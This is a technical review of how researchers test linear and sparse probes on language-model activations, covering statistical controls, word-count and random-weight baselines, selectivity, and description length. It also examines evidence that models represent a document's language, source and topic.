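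Choosing the layer on validation texts brings the expected score back to 50 percent. Another remedy is label permutation, in which the researcher shuffles the labels among the texts and repeats the whole procedure, including training at every layer and picking the best. Doing this 1,000 times shows how high the best score gets by luck. If 10 of the shuffled runs match or beat the real result, the p-value is (10 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.011. The shuffled runs use the same activations as the real one, so they also reproduce the similarity between layers. Shuffling only after picking the layer would miss the selection error.

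Shuffling the labels a few times is enough to check that the procedure has no leak. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on a three-way task in 13 models and got accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.332, almost exactly the one-third expected by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* averaged ten shuffles, but ten shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/11, however good the probe is.

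*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily false sentiment findings appear without a correction for multiple tests. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper ran 300 IMDb sentences through BERT, a widely studied Google language model, after replacing all of its weights with random numbers. For each layer, it averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which the averages varied, and tested each direction for a correlation with sentiment. Several passed the usual significance threshold, although the network had learned nothing. The correction was left out on purpose, and according to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive it. The paper describes a second kind of false finding as harder to catch, in which a result is well above chance but no better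 than the same analysis would give on a random network.

### Baselines, from word counts to human raters

| Baseline | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Text length and similar features | The score isn't only due to format |
| Word counts, such as bag-of-words or TF-IDF | The score isn't only due to the words in the training texts |
| Token embeddings, before the first layer | The layers add something |
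| The same model with random weights | Training matters |
| Random neurons or directions | The chosen ones are unusually informative |
| The model's own answer when asked | The activations contain information that the answer doesn't |
| A model fine-tuned on the labels | The probe is a competitive detector |
| Agreement between human raters | Nothing directly, since this is a rough upper limit |

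Length is the easiest baseline to run, and the near-perfect AG News result that Kantamneni and colleagues attributed to text length shows why it is worth running. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which probes for the language level of learners' essays, uses a baseline that takes three inputs, which are essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

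A bag-of-words classifier uses how often each word occurs and ignores word order. TF-IDF does the same but gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a TF-IDF classifier. The paper reports the probe's peak score minus the score of the stronger baseline. Choosing the peak can inflate the probe's score but not the baseline's, unless the choice is made on separate texts.

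The most useful recent figures for sentiment and toxicity come from Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They compared a TF-IDF classifier trained on single words and word pairs with a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained probes on a larger Qwen model and transferred them to Qwen2.5-3B with a linear map fitted on unlabelled texts. They also ran two harder versions of the test. One left out every test text containing any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier, and the other used positive and negative examples with similar vocabulary.

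| Concept | Classifier | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, top 50 words excluded | AUC, similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Content needing moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | TF-IDF | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
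| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

An AUC of 0.90 for toxicity is weak evidence about a language model, because counting words gets the same score. The sentiment probe beats word counting by a much larger margin, which Lee and Kondor attribute to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Word counting did better than the probe at detecting attempts to bypass safety rules. Some cells are blank because every positive test example contained at least one of the 50 words, which left nothing to test.

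The first of the two harder tests excludes the 50 words that the TF-IDF classifier relies on most, so it removes that classifier's best clues but not the probe's. The moderation result on that test is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.72 to 1.0. In the second test, TF-IDF still reached 0.831 for sentiment, so the matching can't have removed all the verbal clues. Lee and Kondor describe their probe as needing no labels, and compare it with a TF-IDF classifier that reached only 0.668 for toxicity with 25 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500. However, only the transfer was label-free, since the original probes on the larger model used labels.

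Whether a sentiment probe beats word counts also depends on the model. Lee and Kondor trained ordinary probes on two small Pythia models, using short film reviews from SST. The probes reached an AUC of 0.859 in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.885 in the 410-million-parameter one, give or take 0.02 to 0.03. TF-IDF, which uses word counts, reached 0.845, too close to the smaller model's score to tell the two apart.

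Other 2026 papers report that probes beat word counts on properties further from this topic. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, mean-pooled probes for types of reasoning step beat the best text-only classifier overall in three models. The main exception was splitting a problem into parts, a step that models tend to introduce with stock phrases. *Structured but Silent* tested probes for the capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests written with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for both a classifier on short word sequences and one on vectors from E5, a separate sentence-embedding model. The E5 baseline is a stronger test than word counts because its vectors encode much of the text's meaning, though not as Llama represents it.

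A linear classifier can also be trained on the average of a text's token embeddings, the vectors from the model's lookup table. Like a bag-of-words classifier, it gives each word a fixed score, but words with similar embeddings get similar scores. If "dreadful" never occurs in the training texts, TF-IDF can't use it, while the embedding classifier can score it much like "awful". This could explain some of the probe's advantage when Lee and Kondor excluded the 50 best words. Beating TF-IDF therefore doesn't show that the model combines words. Beating averaged embeddings is better evidence, since their score can't depend on word order.

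A model with random weights also preserves a lot of information about words. The same word always starts from the same vector, random layers scramble it in a fixed way, and a probe can learn to recognise the scrambled versions of "awful". This probably explains why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that a simple probe on a BERT with random weights classified the IMDb reviews better than chance. The paper suggests adding variants of this baseline that take little compute, such as randomising one block of layers at a time or using checkpoints from partway through training. It also reports that, for probing, a formal test against a random network removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

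Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, separated the contribution of embeddings from that of training the layers above them. They used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and randomised only those layers. For parts of speech, a probe scored 91.3 percent on the embeddings, 95.7 percent on the random layers and 97.8 percent on the trained first layer. For the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase, the figures were 75.9, 77.6 and 86.4 percent. Training the layers therefore accounted for less than half of the improvement over embeddings for parts of speech, but most of it for phrase types. These are token-level concepts, but the same three-way comparison would work for sentiment.

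A weaker control replaces the activations with random vectors of the same size, as *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) does. These vectors contain no information about the text, so any classifier should score at chance on new examples. The control can reveal a mistake in the procedure or the effect of unequal classes, but it can't show that training the language model mattered.

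Gurnee and colleagues included random neurons when they compared selection methods. This baseline tests whether the chosen neurons are special. Researchers use random directions in the same way to test a chosen direction, mostly in ablation experiments.

Instead of training a probe, one can ask the model directly or fine-tune a model on the same labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probes with both alternatives and with a TF-IDF classifier, which did significantly worse than the probe when trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets. Combining the probe's score with that of a prompted or fine-tuned model often did better than either alone, which suggests that the two use partly different information. A probe that does worse than a prompted model may still be useful because it takes little compute to run, but it is a poor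 measure of what the model can infer about the text.

Human agreement limits how high these scores can go. If the labels are wrong for a random 10 percent of texts, a perfect probe scores 90 percent, and a probe that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent. Raters also make consistent mistakes, though, and a probe can exceed the limit by learning them.

Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence of label errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13 percent disagreement, so the models' own mistakes may explain some of the difference. Probes trained on the original labels agreed with the three-model vote about as often as the labels themselves did. Some of a probe's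 apparent errors on such a dataset are errors in the labels, and the same is true of toxicity datasets.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's high score comes from the probe rather than the representation. For part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, they built a control task by giving each distinct word one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" got tag 17, every "dog" in the training and test texts had that label. The tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

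| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (percent) | Random tags (percent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score nearly the same on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its score of 97.3 percent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

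Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first and barely more than the 96.3 percent it got on an untrained network. The second layer stood out more clearly in selectivity, with 31.4 compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo learned about grammar.

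*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random tags. Activations contain the identity of the word, which is exactly what the control task requires, so a high control score may be partly due to the representation. The paper's method fits a prompt for the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and other tests suggested that this left little room for the probe to learn the task by itself. Yet it scored 74.48 percent on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones.

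The method doesn't transfer directly to documents. Word labels work because the same words occur in training and test texts. Most documents occur only once, so if each gets a random label, memorising the labels doesn't help on new documents, and every probe scores at chance. Selectivity is then the score minus chance. Barez and colleagues define control tasks more broadly, as random labels on inputs, and the shuffled labels in *Knowing Before Answering* are an example. Such a task is still a useful check for leaks, but it can't distinguish a linear probe from a much more powerful one.

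A control for documents has to attach the random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from the reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Transplants from early positions do so more often than those from late ones. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

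For documents, the recurring element could be the discussion thread, the website or the length of the text. A researcher studying toxicity could give each website a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels, then shuffle the real labels within each website and measure how much of the score remains. A closer match to the original control would be to give every word a random number and call a document positive if its words have an above-average total. If a probe learns this rule as well as it learns sentiment, its sentiment score is evidence only that it can add up arbitrary word scores.

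*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to find out whether a model saw a test during training, requires two controls. One is a task with random labels, and the other is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. This classifier is the ordinary baseline described earlier in this section, and for whole documents it is usually more informative than the random-label task.

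### Description length

Two probes can have the same accuracy even though one needed a hundred examples and the other a hundred thousand. Voita and Titov proposed measuring this effort as well. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives probability p_i to the correct label of text i, sending all the labels takes

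L = −Σ_i log₂ p_i

bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a 50–50 guess costs one bit and a confident mistake costs many. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost has to include the probe too.

The online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. Alice sends the receiver the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until every block has been sent. A probe that learns quickly saves bits early on.

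This hypothetical example compares probes on two sets of activations, X and Y, for 1,000 reviews split evenly between two labels. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. The last column shows the probability that each probe typically assigns to the correct label.

| Labels sent | Bits with X | Bits with Y | Typical probability, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 | No probe yet |
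| 101–200 | 32 | 100 | 0.80 and 0.50 |
| 201–500 | 46 | 154 | 0.90 and 0.70 |
| 501–1,000 | 52 | 52 | 0.93 and 0.93 |
| Total | 230 | 406 | |

The final probes are equally good, so an ordinary test would find no difference, but the code lengths show that sentiment is easier to learn from X. When the classes are unequal in size, the fair baseline is a code that uses only each class's share of the texts. If a tenth of the texts are positive, this code needs 0.47 bits per label rather than 1.

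Their other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. Voita and Titov applied both methods to the control task of Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). The variational code needed 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. At the first layer, the figures were 85,000 and 470,000. They repeated the embedding comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

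The difference between trained and random layers is also clearer. For phrase types, the online code was 1,149,000 bits long with the embeddings, 1,081,000 with random layers and 570,000 with the trained first layer, so random layers shortened it only slightly.

Description length suits documents because it needs no artificial labels, and a researcher can compute it for a TF-IDF classifier too. It still depends on the type of probe and, like accuracy, can't distinguish a property from something correlated with it. If toxic comments in a dataset are always shorter than the others, comment length alone gives a very compact code for the toxicity labels.

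### Does capacity matter for a linear or sparse probe?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe has too little capacity to memorise patterns, which makes its score a more reliable sign that the model represents the concept. Their basic point is sound, because if a representation preserves the whole text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can compute any property of that text. Its success then reflects the probe's ability rather than what the model represents. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the most selective probes were linear or close to it. Their larger probe tended to mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the larger probe detected "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and combined them itself.

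Even a linear probe has many parameters when the activations have many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, it can nearly always fit any labelling of 1,000 training texts perfectly, including a random one. The linear probe on ELMo learned 71 percent of the random tags, although there were 45 possible tags.

A sparse probe has few weights, but choosing its neurons is also a form of fitting. A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five, so specifying one set takes about 63 bits. That is a lot for 200 training texts with one bit of label each. Even when the probe uses only one neuron, the best of 16,384 neurons unrelated to the label would classify about 64 percent of 200 balanced training texts correctly if the neurons were independent. So the neurons, like the weights, have to be chosen using only the training texts.

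For documents, a proper test set mostly prevents memorisation from inflating a probe's score, because memorising training texts doesn't help with new ones and usually hurts. Lee and Kondor trained probes to judge whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 scores from simpler probes as input. In their smallest model, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.73 on both training and test pairs. A probe given every product of two scores had an AUC of 0.995 on the training pairs and 0.82 on the test pairs. Overfitting inflated the second probe's training score, but its test score was still a sound estimate of how well it did on new pairs, and was higher than the linear probe's. Capacity inflates a test score only if the training and test texts share something useful to memorise, such as words, authors or near-duplicate passages.

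Lee and Kondor also object to sparse probes in particular. They prove that, under some technical conditions, models with the same final outputs can have final activations that differ by any invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift. They argue that a good family of probes should give the same answers for two such models. Linear probes meet this requirement because a change of coordinates turns one linear probe into another, but sparse probes don't, because the change can spread a concept over many more coordinates. The proof covers only the final layer, though, and the objection is much weaker for neurons, which have a privileged basis.

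Limiting a probe's capacity also doesn't prevent it from relying on misleading clues in the data. The single SAE latent described earlier was about as simple as a probe can be, yet it separated human from ChatGPT writing largely by punctuation. A simple probe can be more vulnerable to such a clue than a complex one, because an accidental difference between two sets of texts is often simpler than the concept the researcher wanted to measure.

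## Can a document's topic, language and source be read from a model's activations?

Linear probes generally identify a document's topic, language and source (the collection it comes from) with accuracy well above chance. Topic is distinct from the other two, since a speech in French can be about fishing or taxation, and a patent can describe a drug or a gearbox. Researchers have found single neurons that respond to one language, such as French, or to one source, and have shown that the model uses them. The evidence for topic comes mostly from probes on whole activation vectors, where it is harder to rule out that the probe only detects which words a document contains.

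### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues looked for what they call context neurons, which respond to the kind of text a token appears in. They used seven Pythia models, which are open GPT-style models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order. That text was the Pile, a large collection drawn from many sources. The probes covered three properties, with nine categories each.

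| Property | Texts | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 28,084 passages from European Parliament proceedings (Europarl) | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish |
| Programming language | 5,397 source files from GitHub | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML |
| Source | 8,413 passages from the Pile | GitHub code, medical abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, court documents, Hacker News, scientific preprints, Enron emails, US patents |

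They averaged the neuron activations over each passage of up to 512 tokens and trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each category. About one passage in nine was positive, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.20. They cut the parliamentary passages from random points in the documents, because the beginning might reveal the speaker's country. HTML and XML had the lowest scores, probably because those files contain a lot of ordinary prose.

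The one-neuron probes revealed neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost exclusively in one context. The paper describes three in detail (for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents) and shows 21 more.

Gurnee and colleagues also recorded each neuron's activation at every token, inside and outside its context, to rule out neurons that respond only to French nouns, for example. The most informative comparison is between occurrences of the same token. The word "return" is a keyword in many programming languages, but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code, so the difference has to come from the preceding text. This is better evidence of document-level information than a high score on averaged activations, because a classifier that gives each word a fixed score couldn't reproduce it. They suggest that such neurons help the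 model interpret ambiguous tokens such as "die", which is a verb in English and an article in German.

### Removing one neuron

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron at zero for every token and measured the change in loss. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Zeroing the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8 percent, while zeroing one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2 percent.

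Suppose a model's loss on French is 3.0, using natural logarithms, which corresponds to a typical probability of 4.98 percent for the right token. An 8 percent rise in loss lowers that probability to 3.92 percent, while a 0.2 percent rise lowers it only to 4.95 percent.

Removing the French context neuron raised the loss on French text, which is evidence that the model uses the neuron there. The loss in other contexts barely changed, but this is weak evidence about how the model uses the neuron. Its activation is already close to zero outside French text, so fixing it at zero has little effect there.

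The larger model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as the smaller one's 12,288, and the effect of removing a single French neuron was about 40 times smaller. With only two models, the similarity between these ratios could be a coincidence. The larger model may have many neurons that carry overlapping information about French, or its later layers may recompute the language from the surrounding words. Removing a single neuron can't distinguish these explanations. Removing more and more French neurons together would be a better test, since the loss should rise steeply once few substitutes remain. The 0.2 percent shows that the larger model depends very little on this neuron, not that it makes little use of information about the language.

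For programming languages, small probes scored better in larger models, and some contexts had a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size. Single neurons therefore didn't become less informative in general as models grew. A larger model can have neurons that match a context more closely while depending less on each one.

### Why a French neuron may not mean only "French"

Gurnee and colleagues write that these neurons appear to have a single meaning, but they don't claim that they do. One difficulty is deciding what counts as French. Their French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside code comments, which are usually in English. This behavior seems sensible in hindsight, but it doesn't match the dataset's labels.

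Rare triggers are harder to find. If a neuron that detects French also responds to an unrelated phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens will miss that phrase about 90 percent of the time. Finding it would mean searching billions of tokens of text that should contain no French and examining the neuron's strongest activations.

The Europarl data is also limited to parliamentary speech, so a neuron for French political speeches would identify French among the nine languages just as well as a neuron for French in general. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their language probes may partly detect style or topic.

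Source labels mix subject and format even more. Patents have their own stock phrases, and medical abstracts share both a subject and a layout, while Wikipedia covers almost every subject. A patent neuron is therefore evidence that the model distinguishes patents from the other eight sources, but little evidence of whether it represents what a patent is about. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could use source neurons to detect whether an input resembles its training data.

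Their probes for facts about people came closer to detecting topic. They looked for neurons that identify an athlete's sport, using the activations at the athlete's surname. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of the neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, including players' names. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

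They also removed single neurons that predict a person's gender, occupation or whether the person is alive. This had very little effect on the model's answers when they asked it to classify people after a few examples. They suggest that either earlier layers had already computed the fact or other neurons also encoded it. The evidence that the model uses a neuron that predicts occupation well is therefore weaker than the evidence that it uses the French neuron.

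### Why predicting words might require the topic

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, give a theoretical reason to expect that a model trained only to predict text would represent topic. Their argument starts with an idealised document whose words are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change the document's probability. De Finetti's theorem says that such a sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity θ and then drawn every word independently given θ. It follows that

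p(x_(n+1) | x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ p(x_(n+1) | θ) p(θ | x_1, …, x_n) dθ.

The left side is the next-word prediction that language models learn to make. On the right, p(θ | x_1, …, x_n) is the posterior, the probability of each value of θ given the words so far. If θ is the document's topic, predicting the next word correctly is equivalent to inferring the topic and averaging over any remaining uncertainty about it.

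Suppose a document is equally likely to be about geology or football. The word "quartz" makes up 1 percent of geology text and 0.01 percent of football text, while "goal" makes up 0.02 percent of geology text and 2 percent of football text. The probability that the first word is "goal" is about 1 percent. If the first word is "quartz", the probability that the document is about geology rises from 50 to 99 percent, and the probability that the next word is "goal" falls to about 0.04 percent.

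The theorem describes probabilities and doesn't say how a model computes them. A giant table listing the right prediction after every possible text would satisfy the equation without representing a topic anywhere. The argument becomes tighter for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the model of topics that Zhang and colleagues used. In LDA, a topic is a list of word probabilities, and each document has its own mixture of topics, such as 70 percent geology and 30 percent politics. To produce each word, LDA draws a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. When the topics are fixed, the probability that the next word is w is

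m_1 β_1(w) + m_2 β_2(w) + … + m_K β_K(w),

where β_k(w) is the probability of w in topic k and m_k is the expected share of topic k given the words so far. Unless one topic's word probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', the full set of next-word probabilities determines every m_k. A perfect predictor's final activation must therefore contain the expected mixture, because the model computes its predictions from that activation. But the step from activations to probabilities is nonlinear, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the mixture.

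### Testing the argument on artificial documents

Zhang and colleagues first created documents that fit the theory exactly. They defined five topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each. They trained two small language models from scratch on these documents, one to predict the next word, as GPT does, and the other to predict hidden words from the visible words on both sides, as BERT does. They then trained a linear probe with a softmax output on 1,000 new documents to predict each document's true topic proportions, and tested it on another 1,000.

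For comparison, they fitted LDA itself and trained a word embedder, which learns one vector per word together with the probe. The scores below are the percentage of documents for which the largest predicted topic matched the true largest topic. A higher α makes the topic proportions more even, so the largest topic is harder to identify.

| α | GPT-style model | BERT-style model | Word embedder | LDA |
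|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| 0.8 | 75.5 | 51.5 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 1.0 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |

The word embedder beat both language models in every setting. It had an advantage because its vectors were trained on the topic proportions, while the language models were trained only on the text. Still, its scores show that a probe can do this well without a language model. The vectors only need to identify the words, and the probe can learn which topic each word indicates.

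Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control similar in spirit to Hewitt and Liang's. They created five sets of topics, trained a language model on documents from each, and tested every model on all five sets of documents, fitting a new probe each time. If the activations only encoded which words were present, the probes should do about equally well on every set. Probes on the GPT-style models did well only on documents from the set the model was trained on. The BERT-style models showed the same pattern more weakly.

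The control rules out activations that are just arbitrary labels for words, but not a model that gives similar vectors to words that often occur together, since that grouping would also be specific to one set of topics. The GPT-style model's best results came from the last token's activation alone, which is better evidence that it combines information across the document. One word is poor evidence about a mixture of five topics, so that activation must contain information from the earlier words.

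### Testing it on real text

For real documents, Zhang and colleagues used pretrained models and two collections, 20 Newsgroups and WikiText-103 (high-quality Wikipedia articles). The true topic mixtures of these documents are unknown, so the team fitted LDA to each collection and used its estimates as labels. The table gives the percentage of documents for which the probe's largest topic matched LDA's.

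| Model | 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 20 Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| BERT (110M) | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

The 20 LDA topics aren't the 20 newsgroups, so 61.4 percent doesn't measure how often the probe identifies the right newsgroup. Every trained model beat the one with random weights, so training clearly matters. But the random model got 58.1 percent on WikiText-103, far above the 5 percent expected from guessing, so much of that score requires no language learning. Model size made little difference. Llama 2, with more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, scored only 1.2 points higher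 on 20 Newsgroups with 20 topics.

Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-2 and Llama 2 generally do better than BERT. The gap is convincing on 20 Newsgroups, which has 7,532 validation posts. On WikiText-103, they validated the probes on just 60 articles, so a score of 87 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. The gap between BERT and the smallest GPT-2 there is about one article.

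A more basic limitation is that LDA ignores word order and estimates topics from word counts alone. A probe that matches LDA's labels therefore cannot show that a language model represents more about topic than can be inferred from word counts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is unlikely to use LDA's topics internally.

### Is real text exchangeable?

Zhang and colleagues accept that real text isn't exchangeable. After "United", for example, the word "States" is far more likely than the topic alone would suggest. They argue that topic depends so little on word order that the theory should still hold approximately. They also list sentiment as a property to which their argument might extend, but assuming exchangeability is much riskier there. Swapping "superb" and "dull" in the film review "The cast is superb, but the film is dull" leaves the topic unchanged but reverses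 the verdict on the film.

Topic isn't fully exchangeable either. An article about a city may move from its history to its transport system. In the transport section, the next word depends mainly on the current subject, but LDA would predict it from the mixture of topics in the whole article. A good language model should keep track of the current subject. That may be why averaging all the tokens worked best on the real collections, although the last token had worked best for the GPT-style model on artificial documents. Shuffling the words of real documents and measuring how much the probe's score falls would test exchangeability more directly, but the experiments didn't include this.

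Over 701,243 tokens from 20 Newsgroups, GPT-2 predicted slightly better at positions where the probe had identified the right topic, after adjustment for the document and the position within it. Prediction error was 0.15 lower at those positions, while the unexplained variation had a standard deviation of 3.22. With so many tokens, even an effect this small is statistically significant. The result is only a correlation, since a clearly written passage could make both the topic and the next word easier to predict.

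A follow-up paper, *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), extends the theory beyond exchangeable words. One case it covers is a sequence generated by hidden states, where the activation should encode the probability of each state given the text so far. Such a sequence is closer than exchangeable words to a document whose subject changes. Probes recovered the predicted information from transformers, including on data unlike the training data, but the tests were limited to settings where the theory specifies what the activations should encode.

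### Topic probes in current models

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained linear probes on nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They averaged the activations over each text. Ten of their 24 classification tasks are about the topic of news articles, tweets or encyclopedia entries. The encyclopedia task, DBpedia, sorts short descriptions into types such as company, village and athlete, so its categories include some occupations.

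The researchers probed the residual stream after the last layer and about 60 percent of the way through the model. At the earlier point, they also probed the rescaled version of the stream that enters the feed-forward part. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the nine models. The tasks have different numbers of categories, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Task | Last layer | 60 percent depth | Feed-forward input at 60 percent depth |
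|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 91.3 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Tweets | 66.9 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| Nepali news | 89.8 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Gujarati news | 77.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Swahili news | 61.3 | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| isiZulu news | 24.5 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Average of all ten topic tasks | 64.6 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Average of eight sentiment tasks | 50.7 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

Moving from the last layer to 60 percent depth lowered the topic average by 1.2 points and raised the sentiment average by 3.8. Using the feed-forward input improved both, but sentiment gained much more. Odonnat and colleagues chose 60 percent depth after seeing which layers did best on these same tasks, so the gains are probably a little too high.

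The best depth at which to probe for topic also depends on the model family. On DBpedia, moving the probe from the last layer to 60 percent depth raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 91.3 to 93.3 percent but lowered that of the Qwen3 model of the same size from 91.1 to 86.1 percent.

Model size hardly mattered on DBpedia, where last-layer scores ranged from 90.3 to 92.0 percent across all nine models. It mattered more for news in languages that are rarer online, such as Gujarati, where Llama 3's score rose from 62.5 percent with 1 billion parameters to 80.5 percent with 8 billion. The smaller model is probably worse at Gujarati, which would lower its score even if it represents topics well in English.

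Two other studies compared layers for topic and got different results. Zhang and colleagues found earlier and later layers about equally good for recovering LDA's mixtures. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) used activations from a small ERNIE model as the input to a topic model for 20 Newsgroups. One of its metrics was purity, which measures how much of each discovered group of posts comes from a single labelled category. The final layer did best, with a purity of 0.520, against 0.512 at three-quarters depth and 0.501 at the middle layer. These scores depend on the topic model as well as the activations, so they aren't probe accuracies.

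A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer by combining probes from many layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance content in text with a separate linear probe on nearly every layer, from 31 layers in Llama 3.1 8B to 59 in Gemma 4 31B. A second classifier combined the probes' scores, and it was trained only on scores for texts that the probes weren't trained on, to keep it from relying on overfitted scores.

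### How much of this could word counts do?

None of these scores shows that a topic probe beats a bag-of-words classifier. Odonnat and colleagues compared positions inside the models with one another and with dedicated embedding models, but not with a classifier that uses word counts. Such a classifier could easily do about as well on DBpedia, where an entry about a village is likely to contain the word "village".

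In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes beat word counts at identifying reasoning steps and how much is at stake in a conversation, respectively. Those results may not carry over to topic, which individual words usually reveal more directly than either of those properties.

If the probe and a word-count classifier scored equally well, the model might still represent topic, because ordinary test texts are too easy to reveal a difference. A better test would use harder texts, such as a business article about a football club's debts, in which most of the distinctive words relate to sport. If the probe labelled such articles correctly and the word-count classifier didn't, that would be good evidence that the activations contain more information about topic than a list of the words does.

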